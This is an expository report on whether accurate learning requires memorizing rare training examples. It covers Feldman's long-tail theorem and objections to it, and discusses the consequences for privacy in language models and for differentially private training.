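# Whether Learning Requires Memorization, and What That Means for Private Language Models

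## Learning, rare examples and privacy: the background

In machine learning, memorization means that a trained model retains details of particular training examples beyond the general patterns they share. Textbooks have long presented it as the opposite of learning. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) challenged that view by proving that when data contain many rare cases, a learning algorithm loses accuracy if it does not memorize some individual examples. Later theorems extended the argument from the labels of examples to their contents. This matters in practice because companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that includes facts about private people.

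### Training error, generalization error and overfitting

Classification is a common task in machine learning. The CIFAR-10 dataset, for instance, holds 60,000 small colour photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". A learning algorithm receives part of the dataset, called the training set, and returns a model, a rule that assigns a label to any image. Most current models are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce the model's mistakes on the training set. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

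Training error is the share of training examples that the finished model gets wrong. Generalization error is the error rate on new data from the same source, and it is what matters to a user. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require every example the source might ever produce, so developers keep some examples out of training as a test set and use the error on those as an estimate. The generalization gap is the generalization error minus the training error. A model that correctly labels every training image and 89% of the test images has a training error of zero, a test error of 11% and an estimated gap of 11 percentage points. All of this assumes that old and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

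*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, uses a spam filter to illustrate the standard contrast between memorizing and learning. A filter that memorizes stores every e-mail its user has marked as spam and discards a new message only if it matches a stored one. It makes no mistakes on old mail, but a spammer can defeat it by changing a word. A filter that generalizes would pick out words that tend to occur in spam and check new messages for them.

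Overfitting is the milder form of the same fault. A model overfits when it learns patterns that hold in the training set by accident and mislead it on new data. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example from sentiment classification, the task of labelling reviews as positive or negative. Suppose the word "cherimoya", an Andean fruit, occurs in only one training text, which happens to be negative. A model may then give the word a large negative weight and score every later text about cherimoyas as more negative.

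Statistical learning theory made the intuition exact through the notion of capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the central result: given enough data, training error is a reliable guide to generalization error for every model in a class if and only if the capacity of the class is finite. A smaller capacity gives a tighter guarantee, but too small a capacity leads to underfitting, where even the best available model misses real patterns. Practitioners therefore tried to balance the two, often with regularization techniques, which give up some fit to the training data in return for a simpler model. On this view, a model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones that any large dataset contains, has almost certainly overfitted. The theorem does not establish this, because it gives only the condition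 for a guarantee, and a model without one may still generalize well.

### Networks that fit everything

Deep networks turned out to do well without one. Feldman notes that they typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, often while reaching only 50 to 80% accuracy on test data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the true labels of the training images with random ones and retrained standard image networks with the same settings. No pattern connects a random label to its image, so a network can only fit it by recording it in some form. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%.

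| Network | Training labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (image network) | true | image cropping, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Inception | true | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | none | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | true | none | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | random | none | 100% | 10.48% |

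Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. The networks therefore had enough capacity to memorize an entire dataset, so limited capacity could not explain their success on true labels. Regularization did not support that explanation either, since turning it off lowered Inception's test accuracy by about three points and the network still fitted its training data perfectly.

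The random-label test shows that a network can memorize arbitrary labels, but the network might still rely on general patterns alone when the labels are true. The last two columns of the table are better evidence that it relies on more than general patterns. The plain network labels about half of all new images correctly but every one of its training images, so it must get roughly half of the training images right only because it trained on them.

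Theorists have since studied why a perfect fit so often does no harm. One much-discussed finding is "double descent", in which test error falls as a model's capacity grows, rises until the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. A popular explanation is that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, so the question remains open. In the problems theorists had analysed, some algorithm that did not fit all the training data always performed at least as well as those that did. Feldman sought to explain why the best classifiers in practice nevertheless fit all of it. He proposed that fitting odd examples is often useful because of how real data are distributed.

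### The long tail

Word counts are the plainest example of a long tail, a mass of rare kinds of case that together make up a large share of the data. In any large body of text, a few words such as "the" and "of" occur constantly, and many others occur only once or twice. Zipf's law approximates this pattern by taking the frequency of the i-th most common item to be proportional to 1/i, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the first. With 50,000 kinds of item under this law, the thousand most common make up about two thirds of all occurrences, and the other 49,000 share the remaining third. Each of these rarer items is negligible alone, but a model that failed on all of them would fail about a third of the time.

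Feldman applied the same idea within a single class. The label "bird" covers many species, photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of these combinations are far rarer than others. A subpopulation is a group of similar data points that a learner tends to treat alike. Its boundaries depend on how the network represents its inputs, so it may not match any category a person would name. In photograph collections that people have labelled in enough detail to check, such as the SUN collection of scenes, the frequencies within a class are long-tailed.

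A dataset from such a distribution contains many singletons, training examples that are each the only one from their subpopulation. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and about 17% of the samples are singletons. Singletons are difficult to handle because one example provides so little information. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons an example can look rare: its whole class may be small, it may be an unusual but valid member of a large class, or it may be an error.

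Suppose the negative review containing "cherimoya" had instead contained "soporific", a word found in no other training review. A model that gives weight to "soporific" will be right about the next film described that way, while a model that regularization has kept from doing so may miss it. But the two words have identical training counts, so a learner will treat them the same way. Whether memorizing single occurrences helps therefore depends on how much of the tail consists of cases that will come up again.

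### A language model as a classifier

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) point out in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that a language model is also a classifier. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of France is", the label is "Paris". A page of a few hundred tokens therefore supplies a few hundred training examples. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text.

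The idea of subpopulations also applies to language models. The network turns each context into a list of numbers, and contexts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the training data form clusters. Some clusters are huge, while others have only one member, such as the only sentence in the training data that names the treasurer of a village choir.

Unlike image labeling, predicting text often allows several acceptable answers, so developers usually track loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss curves showed overfitting: loss on held-out text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling.

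Memorization begins before that turning point, so stopping training there does not reliably prevent it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found that by the epoch at which a model performs best on unseen strings, it has often already memorized some of its training strings, and sometimes many. Memorization is therefore distinct from overfitting, and a model that shows no sign of overfitting can still have memorized a good deal.

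### Three things called memorization

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Memorization in deep learning* and found that definitions of memorization were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and that some papers used the word simply to mean learning or fitting. Three senses matter most in this report. Label memorization occurs when a model predicts an example's label correctly only because that example was in the training set. Excess memorization is the information, in bits, that a model holds about its training sample beyond what it holds about the underlying distribution. Verbatim memorization means that a language model can reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word or nearly so.

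A classifier can memorize the label of a photograph while storing almost nothing from which anyone could rebuild the picture. Recording which of ten labels belongs to a CIFAR-10 image takes a little over 3 bits, whereas the uncompressed image takes 24,576. Memorizing labels and memorizing content are harder to separate in text, because the labels are themselves pieces of the text. A model that has memorized each next token in a passage can recite the passage. Recitation is not always evidence of memorization, though. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000, which it could do without having seen that exact string.

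The same researchers showed that different measures can disagree about which strings a model memorizes first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. One measure counts a string as memorized once its loss drops below a fixed threshold. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. Two other measures compared the model with one that had never trained on the string, and both put the three strings in the opposite order. A common string shares most of its structure with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and training on the string itself takes longer to make a difference.

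Much of the disagreement about memorization comes from using the word in different senses without saying so. A proof that accurate models must memorize labels does not show that a chatbot must be able to reproduce its training documents, and a filter that stops a chatbot from reproducing them does not remove what is stored in the parameters. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call the word an unfortunate choice because it suggests a student cramming for an exam, when researchers mean a specific technical property of the model.

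### Why privacy is at stake

How often a fact appears in the training data is a rough guide to how sensitive it is. Wei and colleagues contrast a city's postal code, which many documents contain and anyone may know, with a personal phone number that appears in very few. Suppose a choir's web page lists its treasurer's mobile number, and no other training document does. For a language model, the digits are labels that nothing else in the data helps to predict. If the model later completes the treasurer's name with the right number, it has memorized a singleton. Researchers call it extraction when a stranger obtains the number by prompting the model.

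Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, reports on a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October after the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave out his number. Customers of beauty clinics and online pharmacies contacted him with questions and complaints. A chatbot can produce a wrong number by looking up a web page or stringing digits together, so the case doesn't prove memorization, but a memorized number would expose its owner to the same nuisance. Feldman and colleagues note that training text researchers have extracted from ChatGPT includes personal addresses.

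A phone number is an easy case in one respect. It helps a model with almost nothing beyond reproducing that number, so a developer could delete it from the training data with little effect on the model's performance. A medical record that describes a rare reaction to a drug is harder. It may be the only example from which a model could learn to recognize the next such patient, but its rarity also makes the first patient identifiable. If the long-tail argument is right, the examples a model needs for accuracy on unusual cases are the same ones that can expose unusual people. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the outcome of training, protects those people by limiting what a model can learn from their records.

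The first question is whether every accurate learner must memorize training data, or whether memorization results from current training methods and better ones could avoid it. The second is what developers can then promise the people whose words and records are in that data.

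## Label memorization and the long-tail theorem

To ask whether learning requires memorization, Feldman first needed a measure of it that works for any learning algorithm, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. His measure compares two training sets that differ in a single example. Let A be the algorithm, S a training set of n labelled examples, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the i-th example with its label. Then:

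mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S gives xᵢ the label yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i gives xᵢ the label yᵢ]

The probabilities reflect the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose 98 of 100 networks correctly label a photograph of an upturned frog when it is in their training set, but only 13 of 100 do so when it is not. The score is about 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. An ordinary photograph of a frog would score near zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other frog photographs. Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

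By this definition, a model's chance of mislabelling a training example equals its chance of mislabelling that example when trained without it, minus the example's memorization score. So if a network trained without an example would mislabel it nine times in ten, a network trained with the example can fit its label reliably only by memorizing it.

Averaged over all examples, the first probability in the definition is the accuracy on the training set, and the second is the accuracy on examples the model has not seen. The expected average score therefore equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible difference because the second model has one fewer training example. For the plain network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the average is about 0.48. No score can exceed 1, so at least 30% of the training labels must have scored above 0.25. For a network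 trained on random labels, the average was about 0.9, and none of that memorization helped with new images. Whether memorization is useful depends on the data, so the next step is to model how data with many rare cases arise.

### A model of rare cases

The simplest version has N distinct points, each standing for a whole subpopulation and having one correct label. The learner is given the probability of each possible labelling, but not which one is true. In the case that matters most, seeing the labels of some points gives little or no information about the labels of the others, so the learner can only guess the labels it hasn't seen.

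The learner does not know how common each point is either. Feldman starts from a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, which might follow Zipf's law. He picks a weight for each point independently at random from the list, then divides the weights by their total to get frequencies that sum to 1. The training set consists of n independent draws from the resulting distribution.

The error is averaged over all these random choices. The benchmark is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same n examples, which may be far from zero because some points never appear in training. When the labels contain no mistakes, the best algorithm predicts the observed label for every point it has seen and the most probable label for every other point. It fits the training set perfectly and does not need the prior as an input.

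### The cost of not fitting a label

Theorem 2.3 of Feldman's paper puts a price on departing from that strategy. For singletons it reads:

error of A ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A mislabels)

The full theorem adds similar terms for points that occur twice, three times and so on. The price per singleton is

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point and E denotes an average over the possible frequencies. In words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that the learner has seen exactly once. A point of frequency α occurs exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so these are the weights to use in averaging α, and the factor n cancels.

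The proof begins with the fact that the data model draws frequencies and labels independently, so labels carry no information about frequencies. Given the training set, the expected error is then the sum, over all points, of the probability that the algorithm mislabels the point times the point's expected frequency. The best algorithm makes no errors on points it has seen and as few as possible on the rest. Any other algorithm's excess error is therefore at least the total expected frequency of the seen points it gets wrong. The last step replaces the expected frequency of each singleton with τ₁.

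That last step contains an error. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) points out that the weights are independent only before they are divided by their total. After that, how often the other points occur can be evidence about this point's frequency, and τ₁ does not account for that evidence. Three points whose weights are each 1 or 2 show the problem. If the first point has a third of the total weight, the other two must have equal weights. If it has a quarter, one of the others must weigh twice as much as the other. Very unequal counts of the other two points in the training set are therefore evidence for a quarter over a third.

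The same paper gives an exact counterexample to the theorem. As n grows, the penalty in the theorem exceeds the learner's true excess error by a factor of roughly (2/15)(4/3)ⁿ, which is over 200,000 at n = 50. The case is contrived because the prior changes with n, the learner errs only on an increasingly rare pattern of counts, and both the penalty and the excess error shrink to zero. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* also proves a valid bound in the same model, but cautions that the guarantees for long-tailed data need further analysis.

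A short calculation avoids the faulty step for a learner that mislabels every singleton with probability at least c, whatever else the training set contains. By the sound part of the proof, its excess error is at least c times the total frequency of the singletons. The average of that total over all training sets is nN × E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], which equals τ₁ times the expected number of singletons. The theorem's figure of τ₁ excess error per mislabeled singleton is therefore correct for this learner, but it can fail for one that mislabels singletons only in selected training sets, where doing so happens to add less error.

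### Atypical examples and outliers

A singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/n. Memorizing the label of such an atypical example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation, which lowers the generalization error by about 1/n. Or the singleton may be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that the learner will probably never see another example from it, in which case memorizing its label gains almost nothing.

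Ideally, a learner would memorize the atypical examples and skip the outliers, but it cannot tell them apart after seeing each only once. Every point received its weight in the same way, so any two points that occur once in the training set have the same expected frequency. A learner that skips the outliers must therefore skip atypical examples too. If the labels are correct, memorizing an outlier does no harm, because the learner would otherwise have to guess its label. The learner does best to memorize all of these points, even though most of them may turn out to be useless.

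*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case with 2ⁿ subpopulations. About n of them are "heavy", each with a frequency near 1/(2n), and the "light" ones share the other half of the probability. With n = 1,000 training examples, about 500 come from heavy subpopulations and 500 from light ones. Roughly 300 heavy subpopulations occur exactly once. Practically all 500 light examples are also the only ones from their subpopulations, because there are almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ light subpopulations.

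About 15% of new cases will belong to the 300 heavy singletons, and essentially none to the 500 light ones. A learner that could distinguish the two groups could ignore the light examples with no measurable loss. Otherwise, it has to memorize all 800 labels to benefit from 300. Brown and colleagues contrast this with a uniform distribution over n subpopulations, where about 37% of the examples are singletons and every one is worth memorizing.

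The penalty for ignoring singletons thus depends on how much probability belongs to subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total probability of those with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. If no subpopulation has a frequency within a wide enough range around 1/n, the penalty is negligible even when there are many singletons.

The same uncertainty explains why the older theory led to the opposite advice. A bound on generalization error that doesn't depend on the prior must also hold when every singleton is an outlier. Fitting singletons brings no benefit in that case, so a developer who used such a bound to choose how many labels to memorize would not fit any of them.

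### A worked example with Zipf's law

Feldman also calculates the added error from not fitting singletons in his example with Zipf frequencies and N = n = 50,000, where about 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. The added error per singleton, τ₁, is about 0.47/n, so a subpopulation seen once has a little under half the average frequency of 1/n. Multiplying the two gives 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8%, which is the probability that a new case comes from a subpopulation the learner has seen exactly once.

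Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a subpopulation's label can't be predicted until an example of it has been seen. A guess is then wrong nine times in ten. About 17% of new cases come from subpopulations that never occurred in training, so the lowest possible error is about 15% (0.9 × 17%). Another 8% come from subpopulations that occurred exactly once. A learner that guesses on these singletons instead of memorizing them adds about 7 percentage points to its error (0.9 × 8%).

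| Occurrences of the subpopulation in training | Share of new cases | Error rate if the learner memorizes singletons | Error rate if it guesses on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 90% | 90% |
| One | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| Two or more | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| All new cases | 100% | 15.3% | 22.5% |

The figure of 17% appears twice because the share of singletons in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next draw will be something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used this principle in breaking German ciphers. The average memorization score in the example also equals the best learner's generalization gap. The learner has zero training error and a gap of 15.3 points. Each singleton scores 0.9, because the learner always labels it correctly when it is in the training set and does so one time in ten when it isn't. All other examples score zero, since another copy supplies the label.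 The average is therefore 17% × 0.9, or 15.3%.

Some singletons are much more useful than others. By the same formula, about 2,450 of the 8,500 come from subpopulations with a frequency of at least 1/(2n), and these account for two thirds of the benefit. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/n, about a fifth of the average for a singleton.

### Wrong labels and continuous data

Real datasets contain labelling mistakes, and a learner that memorizes singletons will memorize some of them. Memorizing singletons can still be the best policy. For each singleton, Feldman takes the probability that the observed label is correct and subtracts the probability of the most likely alternative. If this margin is at least κ (kappa), not fitting the label adds at least κ times as much expected error as it would if the data had no labelling mistakes.

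Suppose a labeller gives each image its true label with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of ten labels at random. About 18% of the labels are then wrong. A singleton's label is still 82% likely to be correct, and each alternative is only 2% likely, so κ is 0.8. A learner that does not fit the labels of singletons would therefore lose 80% as much accuracy as it would with clean labels. In well-represented subpopulations, however, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorizing a wrong one reduces accuracy. Fitting every training label is thus no longer the best strategy, and the best learner may have to memorize some mistakes and correct others.

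The model also simplifies by assuming that the same point can occur again, whereas a new photograph will almost never match an old one pixel for pixel. One could even alter a classifier to mislabel only its training photographs, with no measurable effect on its generalization error. The argument therefore carries over to photographs only if a classifier's output on a training example affects its output on similar ones.

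Feldman calls this property subpopulation coupling and measures it by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. For a singleton, the probability of any given prediction on the example itself differs by at most 1 − λ from the probability of the same prediction on a random new member of its subpopulation. At λ = 1 these probabilities match and the penalty is unchanged. For smaller values, the penalty shrinks in proportion to λ. The extended theorem assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that all members of a subpopulation share a label.

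The clearest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything outside it, a single training example determines the label the classifier gives to its whole subpopulation, so λ is 1.

Linear classifiers also qualify when the data have many more dimensions than there are examples. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and decides by its sign, and its weights are a combination of the training examples. If members of one subpopulation point in broadly similar directions, and different subpopulations are almost at right angles, the other examples have almost no influence on the decision about a singleton. To classify the singleton with a clear margin, the algorithm has to let it contribute substantially to the weights, which also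 pulls other members of its subpopulation to the same side. Feldman proves that λ is then close to 1 with high probability. In his example with randomly placed clusters, on the order of n² dimensions is enough, which would be billions for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. For deep networks he argues only by analogy, since in their last layer they share some properties of nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers.

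### Learners that limit memorization

The results so far concern fitting, and the definition of mem turns them into results about memorization. Feldman calls an algorithm γ-memorization-limited if no example in any training set has a mem score above γ (gamma). Strong regularization or model compression can impose such a limit, as can differential privacy, for which he derives a similar bound.

Corollary 4.6 gives a lower bound on excess error. Averaged over the labels a singleton might have had, the algorithm mislabels it with probability at least p − γ, where p is the chance that the best guess based on the rest of the data would be wrong. The minimum excess error is τ₁ times the sum of these bounds over all singletons, each multiplied by the margin for noisy labels. With ten equally likely, independent labels and no noise, the minimum is (0.9 − γ) × τ₁ × the expected number of singletons.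 The flaw in Theorem 2.3 does not affect this case, because the limit applies to every singleton in every training set.

For γ = 0.5 and Zipf frequencies, Feldman obtained these values:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Minimum added error at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

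In the earlier example with 50,000 of each, the added error is 0.4 × 8%, or 3.2%. With more data per subpopulation, the limit adds less error in absolute terms but more relative to the achievable error, nearly doubling it in the first row.

If labels are unpredictable until seen, and subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n hold a substantial share of the data, then no algorithm that limits the memorization of every label can reach near-optimal error, whatever the model or training method. The unpredictability can also be computational, as when a simple rule connects the labels but no efficient algorithm can find it. How well real data meet these conditions is debatable, and *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) used experiments to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

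The theorem also concerns only labels, and it does not require a model to be able to reproduce its training images or text. The labels of all 8,500 singletons in the Zipf example total about 28,000 bits, slightly more than one uncompressed CIFAR-10 image.

### Related results for other kinds of model

Memorization can be necessary even without a long tail. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with more features than examples. Each training value contains random noise, and memorizing means fitting these values more closely than the noise seems to justify. With twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, the largest training error compatible with the best predictions is about 0.0002 by their formula, a fiftieth of the noise variance. When training error is well above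 that level, prediction error grows at least in proportion to it. The best method still uses a little regularization, so a perfect fit is not required. The result covers methods whose predictions depend linearly on the training values, and nearly all methods if the noise and the true weights follow bell curves.

Other work shows that memorization can help, but not that it is necessary. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) analysed small image networks trained by gradient descent. Each input in their model contains a pattern shared by its class and a second part that varies between examples. Earlier theories treated the second part as pure noise, which made memorizing it harmful. Xu and Chen let the noise have a different structure in each class. A network that memorizes the noise then learns that structure and classifies unusual members of the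 class more accurately. The benefit depends on how balanced the data is, since their bound on the error for unusual members of one class gets worse as other classes grow.

In Feldman's model, a memorized singleton helps only with later cases from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that memorization can help more broadly in a linear model where each example combines a few features, some common and some very rare. Most examples contain at most one rare feature, so once the learner knows the effects of the common features, it can work out the effect of a rare one from a single example. It can then make predictions for cases that combine several rare features, even if no training example combined them.

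They also trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits, and mixed in characters from other alphabets that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately and memorized the training data could handle new sums containing two of these characters. Networks did much worse when strong regularization kept them from memorizing, and so did networks that could not combine what they had learned about separate images.

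## The theorem's assumptions and the objections to them

Feldman's conclusion is that an accurate learner has to memorize the labels of most singletons, including many that will never be of use. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, make up much of the data.
2. The rest of the data does not reveal the label of a rare case.
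3. The learner does not know which rare cases will come up again.
4. The goal is near-optimal error.
5. The amount of data is fixed.

### More data

If the number of subpopulations is finite, a large enough training set removes the singletons. With N equally common subpopulations, about N ln N examples leave only a handful. For N = 5,000 that is about 43,000 examples, after which the learner will, on average, have missed one subpopulation and seen eight or nine exactly once. The frequency of each subpopulation is then far above 1/n, and memorizing individual labels gains almost nothing.

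Singletons disappear more slowly as the sample grows if subpopulations have unequal frequencies. If the same 5,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law, a sample of 50,000 contains about 1,000 singletons, compared with about two if they are equally common. Bringing the expected number below one takes about 380,000 examples under Zipf's law, compared with 55,000 under equal frequencies. For a task with a closed list of cases, such as reading printed digits, a developer may still be able to collect enough data to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

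Language has no closed list, because new people, places and products keep appearing as the sample grows. Suppose the number of subpopulations is unlimited and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.25. A standard calculation then gives:

| Training examples | Singletons | Share of the training set | Share of new cases from subpopulations seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,200 | 12% | 2.5% |
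| 5,000,000 | 248,000 | 5% | 1.0% |

With a hundred times more data, there are forty times as many singletons, but ignoring all of them reduces accuracy by less than half as much as before. In open-ended data of this kind, the number of labels worth memorizing grows without limit, while the total benefit of memorizing them slowly shrinks. More data therefore weakens the accuracy argument for memorization, but it does not reduce the number of people whose records are singletons.

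### Better features

A feature is a property that a model computes from its input, such as the presence of a beak in a photograph. With good enough features, a model might label a rare species as "bird" based on what the species shares with familiar ones, without needing to memorize that label.

The Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and ten classes supports this objection only in part. Suppose better features let the learner guess the label of an unseen subpopulation correctly 80% of the time instead of 10%. Ignoring singletons then adds 1.6 percentage points of error instead of about 7. But the lowest possible error also falls, from 15.3% to 3.4%, so ignoring singletons still raises the error by nearly half. Feldman's figures for two classes have the same ratio, with 4 percentage points added to an optimum of 8.5%. Better features reduce the number of errors that memorization prevents,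 but a learner that ignores singletons still has an error rate well above the optimum unless the features make rare labels almost fully predictable.

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, measured how much features help when differential privacy restricts what a model can take from each example. They trained simple linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 on features from three sources:

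| Source of the features | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image filters | 71.1% | 67.0% | 3 |
| Network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset | 84% | 80.0% | 2 |
| Network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels | 95% | 92.7% | 2 |

The best earlier private network trained directly on pixels reached 66.2% accuracy, with a much weaker privacy guarantee (epsilon 7.53). At epsilon 3, such networks needed about ten times as much private data to outperform the hand-designed filters.

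Factors other than the need to memorize also affect these results. Private training adds noise to every update, which forces the algorithm to take small steps. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the advantage of hand-designed features to faster progress with small steps. Theoretical work is also scarce. According to *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025), only two earlier works had studied features in private learning theoretically, both with several limitations. Still, with ImageNet features, privacy lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in total, so memorizing CIFAR-10 labels could have added little.

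The memorization may instead have shifted to ImageNet, since the privacy guarantee covered the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet photographs used to learn the best features. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides some evidence that features retain details of the images a network trained on. Becker, Konrad and colleagues gave each ImageNet training image one of 100,000 random labels and trained a single extra layer to predict it from the network's final features. The rest of the network learned only the true labels. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, but it failed when given the features of an untrained network.

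The test measures how easily the features distinguish training images, not how much of each image the network stores. The tested network was also trained with labels, unlike the one Tramèr and Boneh used. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that using features learned from another dataset shifts memorization to that dataset. This would help privacy only if the other dataset contains nothing confidential.

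The better-features objection is strong for recognition tasks, where rare cases resemble common ones. It doesn't apply to arbitrary facts, such as the choir treasurer's phone number, because they follow no pattern that features could capture.

### Combining rare and common features

Good common features can also make memorized rare ones more useful, as in the linear model of Zhou and colleagues. In that model, features occur independently with frequencies that follow a power law, and there are many more features than examples. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The learner picks the smallest weights that minimize training error. Without noise, these weights fit every example exactly.

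When the learner estimates the effect of a rare feature from a single example, the estimate includes that example's noise. The expected squared error on a test case that combines t rare features, each seen once in training, is therefore about σ²t, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks with more data.

The result depends on how fast the frequencies of features fall. The exponent of the power law must exceed 1 without noise and 2 with noise, so that few examples contain two rare features. Zipf's law has an exponent of exactly 1, so it meets neither condition. Errors were higher in simulations with that exponent.

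In their experiments with sums of three handwritten digits, the 32,000 training inputs contained 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights, and even fewer nines. Every test input contained at least one nine, mostly in combinations that never occurred in training. Networks that processed the digits separately did well, but a network that mixed the three images starting in its first layer did much worse.

The stricter test used ten characters from other alphabets, with values from 0 to 9. Each appeared once in training. On sums with two of these characters, the simplest of the networks that processed images separately had a test loss of 0.18 without regularization and 2.87 with strong regularization. The network that mixed the images had a loss of about 23 in both cases.

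The test used the same ten images as the training set, so it shows that networks can recombine memorized items, but not that they would recognize a new drawing of the same character. Strong regularization may also do harm in ways unrelated to memorization. Neither the theorem nor the experiment rules out an equally accurate learner that memorizes less. But the value of each added character appeared in only one training example, and a learner could not infer it from common features.

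### Telling atypical examples from outliers

Feldman uses a two-label problem to show the value of knowing which cases matter. Half of the probability is spread over n/2 points with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half over n²/2 points with a frequency of 1/n² each. A learner given the frequency of every point could ignore the rarer group and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. A learner given only the list of possible frequencies loses more than 13 percentage points if it fits just half of its training labels.

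But the better-informed learner would still have to memorize the labels of atypical examples, the more common group. Its extra knowledge would only let it avoid memorizing the outliers.

Some of that ignorance is avoidable, because frequencies in Feldman's model do not depend on labels, so a large unlabelled collection would show which singletons have others like them. Li and colleagues criticize existing theory for grouping valid but unusual examples with noise and errors. They describe tests, developed by other researchers, that try to separate the two. For instance, separately trained models tend to agree on valid rare examples, and small changes designed to fool a model reduce its accuracy less on those examples. Such tests use similarities between examples, which Feldman's simplest model leaves out. The tests could let a developer discard errors and outliers, but a patient with an unusual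 yet recurring condition would remain among the examples worth memorizing.

### Experiments that suppress memorization

An experiment that predates Feldman's theorem seemed to show that networks can learn without memorizing at all. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using six kinds of regularization at various strengths. Several kinds made the networks much worse at fitting random labels but barely reduced their accuracy on true ones. The most effective single method was dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. In other experiments, where only some labels were random, accuracy on new data peaked before the networks had fitted the random labels, which suggests that networks learn shared patterns first.

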